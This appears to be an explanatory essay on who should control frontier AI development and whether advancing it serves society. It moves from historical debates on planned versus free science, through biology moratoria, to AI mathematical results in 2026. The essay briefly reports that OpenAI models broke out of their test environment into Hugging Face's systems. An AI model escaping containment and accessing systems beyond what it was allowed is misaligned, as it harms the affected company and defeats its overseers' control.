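# Who should control the development of AGI, and does advancing the frontier serve society?

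## What is the dispute about, and who builds frontier AI today?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it, and the president of one believes his company has already succeeded. Researchers, governments and the companies themselves disagree about whether this work should continue and, if so, who should control it. Part of the dispute continues an old argument about whether scientists must answer to anyone for what they choose to study, but part is new because no earlier technology was expected to do most of people's thinking for them.

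People often conflate three questions: whether anyone should advance the most capable AI, who may do so, and who may use the resulting systems. Answering one settles very little about the others. For example, someone can want rapid progress run by a government, or accept private companies as builders but object to their selling the product to everyone.

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on September 3, 2026, illustrates fairly well the difference between asking who should control AI development and asking whether to advance it. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas, in its largest training run up to then. OpenAI then slowed the release to add safety tests because it had concluded that Astra might reach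 the "critical" cybersecurity level in the company's own safety framework. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to press on, and it did so under rules it had written itself.

OpenAI did not need any outside authority's approval to release GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the US government had reviewed the model and requested no changes. But the review was voluntary, and its terms expressly ruled out any power of approval before release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

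OpenAI also restricted how people could use Astra. Chosen organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, but neither group got its full abilities. OpenAI let defenders use the launch version to review and patch code, but set it to refuse more advanced work, such as writing a demonstration attack on a known flaw. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. One could reasonably think OpenAI was right to build Astra but wrong to be the sole judge of its release, or the reverse.

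### Two views of what research is for

On one view, discovery is valuable in itself and usually benefits society too, often in ways that nobody planned. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, often expresses this view. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, he described AI as "potentially the ultimate tool to advance the frontier of knowledge", meaning knowledge about the nature of reality. He also expects society to benefit. Fortune (2026) reported his hope that AI will find new materials and solve the energy crisis through fusion or better solar power. His slogan is "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else."

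On the opposing view, research should be judged by its expected effect on the public, even when curiosity motivates it. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, can be used to support this view. It names two conditions that humanity needs if it is to benefit from AI: people must be able to live alongside AI systems while keeping meaningful agency, and relations between rival powers must stay stable enough for such a society to be built. A laboratory can't secure either condition on its own. If Predd and colleagues are right, discovery benefits society only where both conditions hold, and it would be prudent to check whether they do before the discovery is made.

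Some AI companies, like their critics, argue from AI's effects on the public and not only from the value of discovery. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, gives its mission as building advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. Hassabis, who also talks about physics, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that winning means helping humanity to bring AGI into the world safely and for everyone's good, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026).

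Critics also judge AI development by its effect on the public, the standard in Anthropic's mission statement, but they reach a different conclusion. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this and other breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. These leaders are worried about harm to the public.

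Someone who cares about discovery above all need not side with the companies. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. A mathematician who thinks knowledge belongs to everyone has reason to object to that, while someone who thinks only of public safety may well approve. The companies defended the research only by its consequences, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

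The sides all appeal to the public good. They disagree mostly about how large the gains would be, how likely a disaster is, and whose estimates should count.

### Terms that people use loosely

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term is defined by effects and AGI by abilities, so a system can be one without being the other. A system good only at biology might transform medicine and much of the economy without being able to draft a contract, while an AGI that hardly anybody used would not be transformative. Hassabis expects AGI to be transformative. In June 2026 he predicted that it would have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed, so that a century of change would fit into a decade, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

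Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field, a much higher bar than AGI. Officials have begun to use the word more loosely. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reported that on December 2, 2026, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote of discoveries by "American SI companies". SI stands for Super Intelligence, and the companies they meant were Anthropic and OpenAI. The phrase is a label for an industry, not an official finding that either company has built superintelligence.

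The frontier consists of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the research that extends them. A model that hasn't changed can drop off the frontier within months as more capable ones are released.

Training a model produces a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading developers keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse, refuse requests or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes these numbers, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards.

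### Has AGI arrived?

Brockman thinks AGI has arrived. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters at the launch of Astra, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term.

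OpenAI has a testable definition of AGI, which Aminu Abdullahi quotes in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) as "outperforming humans at most economically valuable work". He also points out that OpenAI's launch materials left out the result on GDPval, the company's own benchmark for work of that kind. OpenAI gave more specialised scores instead, including 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems on which the average human tester gets 48%. This is impressive, though the chip company NVIDIA had recently reached 100% by adding elaborate memory and tools to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores roughly 30% alone. A result like NVIDIA's leaves it unclear whether the model or the system around it is supposed to be general.

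Other definitions of AGI use different criteria. Constantin gave OpenAI's as systems generally smarter than humans, which drops the reference to work and so removes the obvious way to check whether a system qualifies. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* defines AGI as having human-like cognitive abilities and being able to teach itself.

Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI than any of these. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed the Einstein Test, which would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. A high score on existing problems would not be enough. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) gives a different version, in which the cut-off is 1901 and the system must reproduce Einstein's papers of 1905.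 Seven weeks after Brockman's briefing, Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI within two to three years, which *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) calculates as roughly 2028 or 2029.

Almost no human would pass the Einstein Test, so it seems an odd measure of whether AI matches people. Hassabis would probably reply that his definition covers the full range of human abilities, including the rare ones. His second complaint, that AI models are uneven, does not depend on genius. In an interview with the newsletter Big Technology around the start of 2025, he said that the models of the time were very strong at some things and "surprisingly weak and flawed" at others, whereas an AGI ought to be robust across the board. He added that anyone who declared AGI in 2025 would probably be doing marketing.

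His expected date for AGI has hardly moved in nearly two years, although he now gives a narrower range and the date is closer. In October 2026 he said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," which is true compared with his other recent statements. In May he had spoken of four years or possibly sooner, as Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported, and in June of three to five. But he had also told Big Technology three to five years, which gives 2028 to 2030 when counted from the start of 2025, and his newest window falls inside that range.

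Other prominent people also disagree with one another. 程 collected several of their answers for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said on a podcast three days after Astra's launch that AGI was here, but then said there was zero chance of thousands of AI agents starting a company like NVIDIA by themselves. The computer scientist Andrew Ng doubts that benchmarks can show whether AGI has arrived. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, thinks superintelligence may still be five to ten years away.

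Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. AI could take over most paid work without ever producing a new theory of gravity, in which case Brockman and Hassabis would both be right by their own definitions. Part of the disagreement is factual, about how reliable the systems are outside their strongest areas, but people can debate control without settling that. OpenAI has already classed Astra as critical for cybersecurity, which bears on who should build and use such a model whether or not it is called AGI.

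### Who builds at the frontier

As of December 2026, the three leading developers are all American. Their strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. Meta also trains large models. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind.

The names of the leading models go out of date quickly. In June, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the closest rivals. DeepSeek and MiniMax led the open-weight models, one point ahead of Moonshot's Kimi. By late November, the latest headlines from Artificial Analysis (2026) covered a different set of models, with GPT-6.2 Astra in second place overall. They also included a small open-weight model from Thinking Machines, an American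 company, so Chinese companies are not the only ones publishing weights.

Claude Fable 5 led the June ranking by four points but was unavailable at the time, so the most capable model anyone could use was an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. The leading developers also hold models stronger than any they have released. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December came from tests of unreleased models. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and, as Anthropic put it, "tightened security around our most capable models".

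Outsiders therefore have little to go on and must judge the frontier by models that are already some way behind it. The three federal bodies that commented on the cryptographic findings saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice on the same day called the findings "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief reported that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two assessments. It also said that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two laboratories and the officials they consult.

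## Should scientists choose their own questions, or should society steer research?

People argued about who should direct research, and for whose benefit, long before frontier AI existed. The dispute took its modern form in Britain just before the Second World War. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, wanted society to organise science around human needs. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who later became a philosopher, thought this would wreck science without meeting those needs.

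### Bernal's case for planning

Bernal (1938) argued in his essay *The Social Function of Science* that starvation, disease, slavery and war continue only because societies keep outdated political and economic systems. He saw no technical reason why anyone should go hungry or do more than three or four hours of unpleasant work a day. Some evils, such as diseases with unknown causes, did require new knowledge, but he expected a serious and well-funded effort to deal with many of those too. He therefore thought that starving useful research of money was only a step away from starving people.

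Bernal didn't think money would be enough. He credited capitalism with giving science its first practical value, but held that science could not fully serve humanity under capitalism. He also wanted scientists to study what people desire, because he thought humanity had often suffered by getting exactly what it aimed for. This asks much more of biologists than looking for a cure, since they have no special knowledge of which desires are worth satisfying. Bernal trusted science with the task mainly because he thought it let people look ahead and consider many sides of a problem at once.

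He pictured scientists working together more freely than the word "planning" suggests. They collaborate willingly, he wrote, and take advice from one another instead of orders from above. He called this communism and expected the rest of society to copy it. Polanyi could have accepted most of that description, but he rejected the idea that scientists should take their purpose from outside science.

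### Polanyi's reply

Fehér's *Science and Liberalism* traces Polanyi's campaign against planned science partly to his 1935 visit to the Soviet Union and partly to Bernal's book. Polanyi gave the argument in full in *The Republic of Science* (1962), starting from the claim that scientists who choose their own problems are already coordinated. If all scientists lost touch with one another, each would carry on for a while with the problems that existing knowledge suggested, but without news of other people's results those problems would run out and science would come to a halt. Chess players on the same team don't depend on one another in this way, and would win as many games if they played in separate rooms.

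Scientists coordinate by adjusting to what others have already found. Polanyi compared them to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces equally and having everyone work alone would fail, because few of the pieces in any one pile would fit together. The group does far better if they all work in sight of each other, so that whenever someone places a piece, the others can see what they can do next. Nobody knows what the finished picture looks like, so nobody can plan it in advance, and the best policy is to leave each step to the person most competent to take it. A supervisor who directed all the helpers would limit them to what one mind can manage.

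Letting scientists choose their own questions would produce chaos if they had no common standard for judging results, so Polanyi explained where that standard comes from. Scientists value work that is plausible, important and original. Each understands only a small part of science but can judge the fields next to their own. These neighbourhoods overlap in a chain that connects astronomy to medicine, so scientists can together form an opinion that none could form alone. That opinion determines who gets posts, which papers are published and where grants should go. Polanyi didn't mind whether the money was public or private, so long as whoever handed it out followed scientific opinion.

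Polanyi also argued that guiding research towards public benefit is impossible, because nobody can predict either the discoveries or their uses. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. His example was a BBC appearance with the philosopher Bertrand Russell in January 1945, when they were asked about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity and neither could think of any. Within months the atomic bomb had exploded. Einstein could hardly have had the bomb in mind forty years earlier, not least because it depended on a dozen or more later discoveries.

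The atomic bomb is an awkward example for Polanyi. Nobody in 1905 could have directed physics toward building one, but by 1942 the American government could, and its secret, centrally directed Manhattan Project succeeded in about three years. Applications become easier to predict as they get closer. Polanyi had a partial answer, since he said he was setting aside the vast amount of work that industrial and government laboratories do.

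Polanyi also relied on an episode that began in 1945, when the physicist Sir Charles Darwin asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Its committees produced vague lists, which the universities seem to have ignored. A recommendation for a new school of analytical chemistry never reached Polanyi, although he was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester. He took all this as proof that a central authority can't improve on scientists' own choices. It is weak evidence, since a plan that nobody carried out can't show what a funded plan would do.

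Another limit of Polanyi's argument is that most of it does not apply to proposals to halt a line of research because it is dangerous. He denied that society can shape science, but he thought it could stop science or whole branches of it, as the Soviet Union had stopped genetics for 25 years. And when he called free science the most efficient kind, he measured efficiency by scientific merit, which excludes the harm a discovery might do.

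### Bush, Kilgore and public money

In the United States, the same dispute was about who would control government funds for science. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed American wartime research, sent President Truman a report called *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which led to the creation of the National Science Foundation (NSF). Bush's central claim was that scientific progress results from "the free play of free intellects" (NSF, 2023, anniversary edition). He wanted the government to pay for basic research, which has no immediate practical aim, and he promised jobs, cures and better weapons in return. The agency he proposed would run no laboratories. Universities and institutes would keep control of their staff, methods and subjects, although the agency would answer to the President and Congress.

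Senator Harley Kilgore, a New Deal Democrat, had already been calling for a foundation that would work on the nation's most pressing problems. According to AEI's *To Reshape Federal Science Funding, Lawmakers Should Look to the Past*, Bush proposed his report to President Roosevelt in order to gain an advantage over Kilgore.

Bush's and Kilgore's ideas each went into a bill, and by February 1946 Kilgore's subcommittee had worked out a compromise. Its report, *National Science Foundation* (Senate Committee on Military Affairs, 1946), kept much of what Bush wanted, including freedom for individual scientists and as little central control as possible. But an administrator appointed by the President would head the agency, at least 25% of its funds would go to the states on an equitable geographic basis, and the social sciences would be eligible for funding. The public would have free access to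 the results of research that the government had fully paid for. The subcommittee defended this much as Polanyi later did, arguing that a scientist cut off from related work soon drifts away from the main stream of science and that the scientist's own work then loses much of its value.

That bill never became law. In 1947 Congress passed a different one, which would have put 24 part-time members in charge of the foundation, most of them from institutions eligible for its grants. Truman refused to sign it. He objected that the foundation would be "divorced from control by the people" and that its members would face suspicions of favouritism however honest they were (Truman Library, 1947). He did not object to paying for basic research or taking scientists' advice. The agency created in May 1950 is headed by a board and a Director (Truman Library, 1950), and the President appoints the Director.

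Under this settlement, scientists largely judge which proposals are good, while elected politicians decide how much to spend and whom to hold responsible. It works because most basic research needs public money. A company that can pay for its own research, as the leading AI developers can, doesn't have to accept these terms.

### Kitcher on what science should avoid

Expert review can identify good science without showing whether the public needs it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher tried to fill that gap in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* with an ideal he called well-ordered science. Kitcher imagines a group of people who together represent everyone's point of view. They start with different preferences, learn from scientists what research might find out, listen to one another and try to reach a consensus. Science is well ordered if it pursues the questions they would choose.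 *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the ideal also covers the moral limits researchers should observe and how society should use their results.

Kitcher doesn't propose putting every grant to a public vote, because people's uninformed preferences may not serve even their own interests. He also doesn't think experts can simply choose for the public, because nobody is an expert on what matters. Brown's *Science in a Democratic Society*, a review of Kitcher's 2011 book, describes how Kitcher later extended the project to the acceptance of scientific claims and to dissent among both scientists and the public.

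The conversation is imaginary. Critics point out that nobody can know what it would conclude, so nobody can measure real science against it. *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (2013) goes further and argues that neither the traditional arguments for democracy nor Kitcher's own reasons support the ideal. The ideal probably still has a modest use, because it gives people a reason to distrust a research agenda that whole groups of those affected had no part in setting, but a government can't use it to decide whether to spend more on batteries or on vaccines.

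Kitcher's argument about harm is more definite. In *Constraints on Free Inquiry*, a chapter of the 2001 book, he discusses research into whether races or sexes differ in natural ability. Defenders of such research often appeal to John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher of free speech. Kitcher replies that Mill valued free speech because it helps people pursue their own idea of a good life, and that some research makes this harder for people who already have the least chance to do so.

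Eigi (2012), in *Two Millian Arguments*, sets out the conditions under which Kitcher thinks research harms disadvantaged groups. Members of these groups have worse lives than others, partly because of lingering beliefs that they are naturally inferior. Findings that support those beliefs revive them, while contrary findings hardly weaken them. Researchers and the public also overrate weak evidence for natural inequality and underrate evidence against it. Kitcher argues that research under these conditions is unlikely to produce knowledge and quite likely to hurt people. He concludes that scientists ought not to do it, and that nobody has a right to free inquiry where it would unfairly add to the burdens of the disadvantaged.

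Kitcher considers the objection that the same reasoning would have silenced Galileo and Darwin. He answers that they defied beliefs almost everyone around them held, so any bias ran against them. He thinks someone who claims there are racial differences today contradicts official opinion but agrees with what many people privately suspect. He would also give free inquiry the benefit of any doubt.

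Even so, he opposes a legal ban. If a state prohibited research into race and IQ, people would infer that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth, and the researchers could compare themselves to Galileo. He expects that withdrawing public funds would backfire in much the same way. He also doubts that scientists would hold back out of conscience, because the people drawn to such research are the most likely to reject his premises.

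Eigi reports Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin's objection that conscientious researchers who abstain leave the field to people with worse motives. Kitcher replied that sometimes nobody else would take up the work, and that when others did, conscientious researchers could still criticise it. Eigi would leave research unrestricted and rely on criticism, following the philosopher Helen Longino. Longino argues that a research community produces knowledge only if it gives critics a public venue, responds to them and treats them as equals, so outsiders may refuse to accept the claims of a community that ignores its critics.

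This might deal with bad science about race, where the harm comes from people believing something false, but it would do nothing about a dangerous virus, which is harmful because the science is right. Kitcher's case against bans has a similar limit, since it depends on the ban feeding a prejudice, and a ban on making a pathogen more contagious would not do that. Talisse and Aikin's objection does apply to dangerous technology. Anthropic and OpenAI used a version of it to defend their work on cryptography.

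### The human right to science

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty that more than 170 states have ratified, gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. It also obliges states to respect the freedom that scientific research requires. Bernal could have cited the right to benefit and Polanyi the freedom of research, and the treaty doesn't give either priority.

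The UN committee that monitors the covenant explained the article in its General Comment 25 of 2020. It said researchers should be free from undue influence on their judgement, have a say in the aims and methods of their work, and be able to share results with colleagues and the public. They may also refuse to take part in projects on ethical grounds. The committee also reads the article as giving people a right to participate in science and in decisions about its direction, as well as to benefit from it.

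States may limit these rights, but Article 4 of the covenant requires that they do so by law, in a way compatible with the nature of the right and solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The committee adds that a limit must be proportionate and that the state must choose the least restrictive measure that would work. It also says that states should act without waiting for full scientific certainty where an activity might cause unacceptable harm, such as serious and effectively irreversible damage or a threat to human life. A government could therefore stop research before anyone had proved it dangerous, but it would need a law and would have to explain why a milder measure wouldn't work.

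All this has limited practical force for AI. General comments guide how a treaty is interpreted but don't bind states as the treaty does. China has ratified the covenant, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, has not.

### Research that scientists stopped themselves

Biologists have several times held back dangerous work before any law required them to. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried that a modified gut bacterium might spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 a committee of eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues worldwide to suspend experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses.

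Researchers complied, and the pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the risk, but kept a short list of experiments off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scheme into rules for the research it funded, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

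People who want scientists to govern themselves usually take Asilomar as their model, but its participants deliberately limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied, and in 1976 it halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and gave the question to a panel of local residents. After about seven months, the city let the research proceed with some extra safeguards. Laypeople had studied a technical question and reached a sensible answer, which is some evidence against Polanyi's view that outsiders can only kill or mutilate research.

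In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had engineered a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread easily between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin presented similar work soon afterwards. The NIH had funded both studies to learn how readily the virus might become a worse threat on its own. Estimates of H5N1's lethality range from 1% to 60% of those infected (Rozell, 2020, *Dangerous Science*). The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about 0.1% of those infected, yet each caused more than a million deaths.

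In November 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the methods. The Dutch government used a rule meant for weapons to make Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish, and granted the licence within days. In February 2012 a World Health Organization panel recommended full publication, and a month later the American board reversed itself. Rozell writes that critics attributed the reversal to pressure from scientists. Both papers came out in full that year.

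The experiments stopped for longer than the papers did. In January 2012 leading influenza laboratories agreed to a voluntary sixty-day moratorium, which was extended and lasted about a year. Laboratories with American funding had to wait slightly longer, until the US health department issued new rules in February 2013. The US government then imposed its own pause, from October 2014 to December 2017, on new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous.

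In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life, a technology still at a much earlier stage. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same version. A mirror bacterium would consist of the reversed versions. Immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might not detect it, and it could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Some of the scientists had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that aim.

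They asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for it unless strong new evidence showed that it was safe. The request has no end date, and it was fairly easy to make because they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and no industry depended on one.

That timing matters because of a dilemma the historian David Collingridge described. Early on, people know too little about a technology to see which controls it needs, and by the time they know enough, too many interests depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which surveys how this has worked out in practice, finds that risks arising from research itself have been easier to manage than many that come from technology already in use. The biologists mostly acted at the easier stage. They also gave up little, since they halted particular experiments and carried on with the rest of their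 field.

### Is frontier AI inquiry or a product?

Someone who thinks frontier AI is inquiry can argue that nobody can predict everything a larger model will be able to do, so researchers have to train it to find out. The training run is the experiment, much like building a collider in physics, and forbidding it would prevent people from learning something. The results can be knowledge by anyone's standard, as the weaknesses in cryptography were. Having a commercial employer doesn't obviously change this, since the covenant doesn't reserve scientific freedom for universities.

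Someone who thinks a frontier AI model is a product can start from Polanyi, whose argument for scientific freedom left industrial laboratories aside. In *The Freedoms and the Control of Science*, the geneticist and Nobel laureate Lederberg (1972) made the point more directly. He opposed any attempt to suppress knowledge, but he noted that scientists also act as entrepreneurs and consultants, and he thought they deserved no immunity from control in those roles. Training a model like GPT-6 Astra on an industrial scale and selling it to customers looks much more like manufacturing than curiosity-driven research.

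Secrecy further weakens AI companies' claim to be doing science. Companies that withhold their weights and methods keep other researchers from seeing their work, which is the condition that lets Polanyi's puzzle-solvers succeed. Publishing everything would make these companies better members of the republic of science, but it would put the public at risk when the results expose flaws in cryptography.

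Treating AI work as a product seems right for training and selling a flagship model, and treating it as inquiry seems right for a small study of how existing models work. Governments already make this distinction for drugs, where a chemist may study a molecule but a company needs approval to sell it. The distinction fits AI less well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* ranks diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest to manage, and a general-purpose model has many of them. Such a model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. In that respect, a training run resembles the H5N1 experiments, which virologists stopped for a year even though the work was clearly inquiry.

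## What has frontier AI delivered to science and society so far?

Defenders of training frontier models usually justify it by its benefits to everyone else, whether it counts as inquiry or as manufacturing. For a scientific result to benefit the public, somebody has to find it, other people have to understand it well enough to use it, and somebody has to turn it into a treatment or a product and show that it works. As of December 2026, the evidence that frontier models can help find results is overwhelming, at least in mathematics. For general-purpose models, most of the later steps are still assumptions.

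### Mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's internal Claude models. Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which govern how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He conjectured that all the zeros, apart from some that are easy to locate, have a real part of exactly 1/2. It follows that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. Many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis now hold too.

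Alpöge published the proof not as an ordinary paper but as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and scientific practice. Volunteers checked the code within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement and not an easier one. Several proof-checking programs then accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, which deals with the worry that the code exploited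 a flaw in Lean.

In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. By mid-October, an AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts have worked through the proof and that one called its implications "staggering".

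Nobody has explained Alpöge's proof in the same way. The checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't show people why, and Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks distilling the ideas will take years. Alpöge also contributed human expertise to the proof by guiding Claude for months.

Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI has also solved the Navier-Stokes problem. In September, OpenAI's model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This was only the second time anyone had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced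 a stronger version of the Navier-Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best measure of the overall change. It ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been resolved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Ranking by mentions stops AI companies from choosing problems that suit their models, but it measures a problem's fame more than its difficulty or usefulness. Some of the recent solutions also came from people working with heavy AI assistance.

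djbinder found no evidence that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes be done by searching many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

By OpenAI's count, its model fully solved roughly 6% of the open math problems it tried. On October 6, the company released 372 results from about 4,000 attempted problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions. Another 27% settle special cases. Complete Lean certificates came with 42% of the results, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

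In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom found a similarly low success rate using a different method. Bloom picked 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, choosing them for interest and difficulty, and each AI had $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two. Models evidently still failed on most hard problems, but they could attempt a great many. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each OpenAI result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, which is little enough that a low success rate hardly matters.

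None of this has helped the public directly so far. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but by too little for any engineer to notice. The best previous method took time proportional to n log n, where n is the amount of data, and the new one raises the log n factor to the power of roughly 0.9999999999999.

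Aaronson still expects practical uses, because he thinks progress in mathematics eventually advances the rest of science and technology. This is a reasonable assumption. Number theory had few uses until cryptographers took it up in the 1970s, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography mattered immediately, though mostly as a danger. But his argument depends on people understanding the new ideas, and hardly anyone understood any of the proofs when they were released. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards one of the conjectures that OpenAI's model proved, yet she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. As Aaronson acknowledges, society could also let AI models understand and apply the ideas, but the benefit would then depend on abilities that these proofs don't demonstrate.

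Some mathematicians think the results have a downside. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied that the group had given no reason why holding back would serve the public and not just mathematicians' careers. The Fields medallist Terence Tao (2026) came closer to giving one a month earlier. He argued that people can invent unlimited open problems, but very few teach mathematicians much in the attempt to solve them, and AI is using those up. If he is right, a proof that nobody understands may use up a problem without giving people the insight that made it worth solving.

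### Everyday research

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied how scientists use AI by combining 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The surveyed scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and said they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

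The seven-hour saving is the scientists' own estimate, and most of the researchers who collected it work for Google, which sells the tools. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted unusually keen users. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend the equivalent of more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced.

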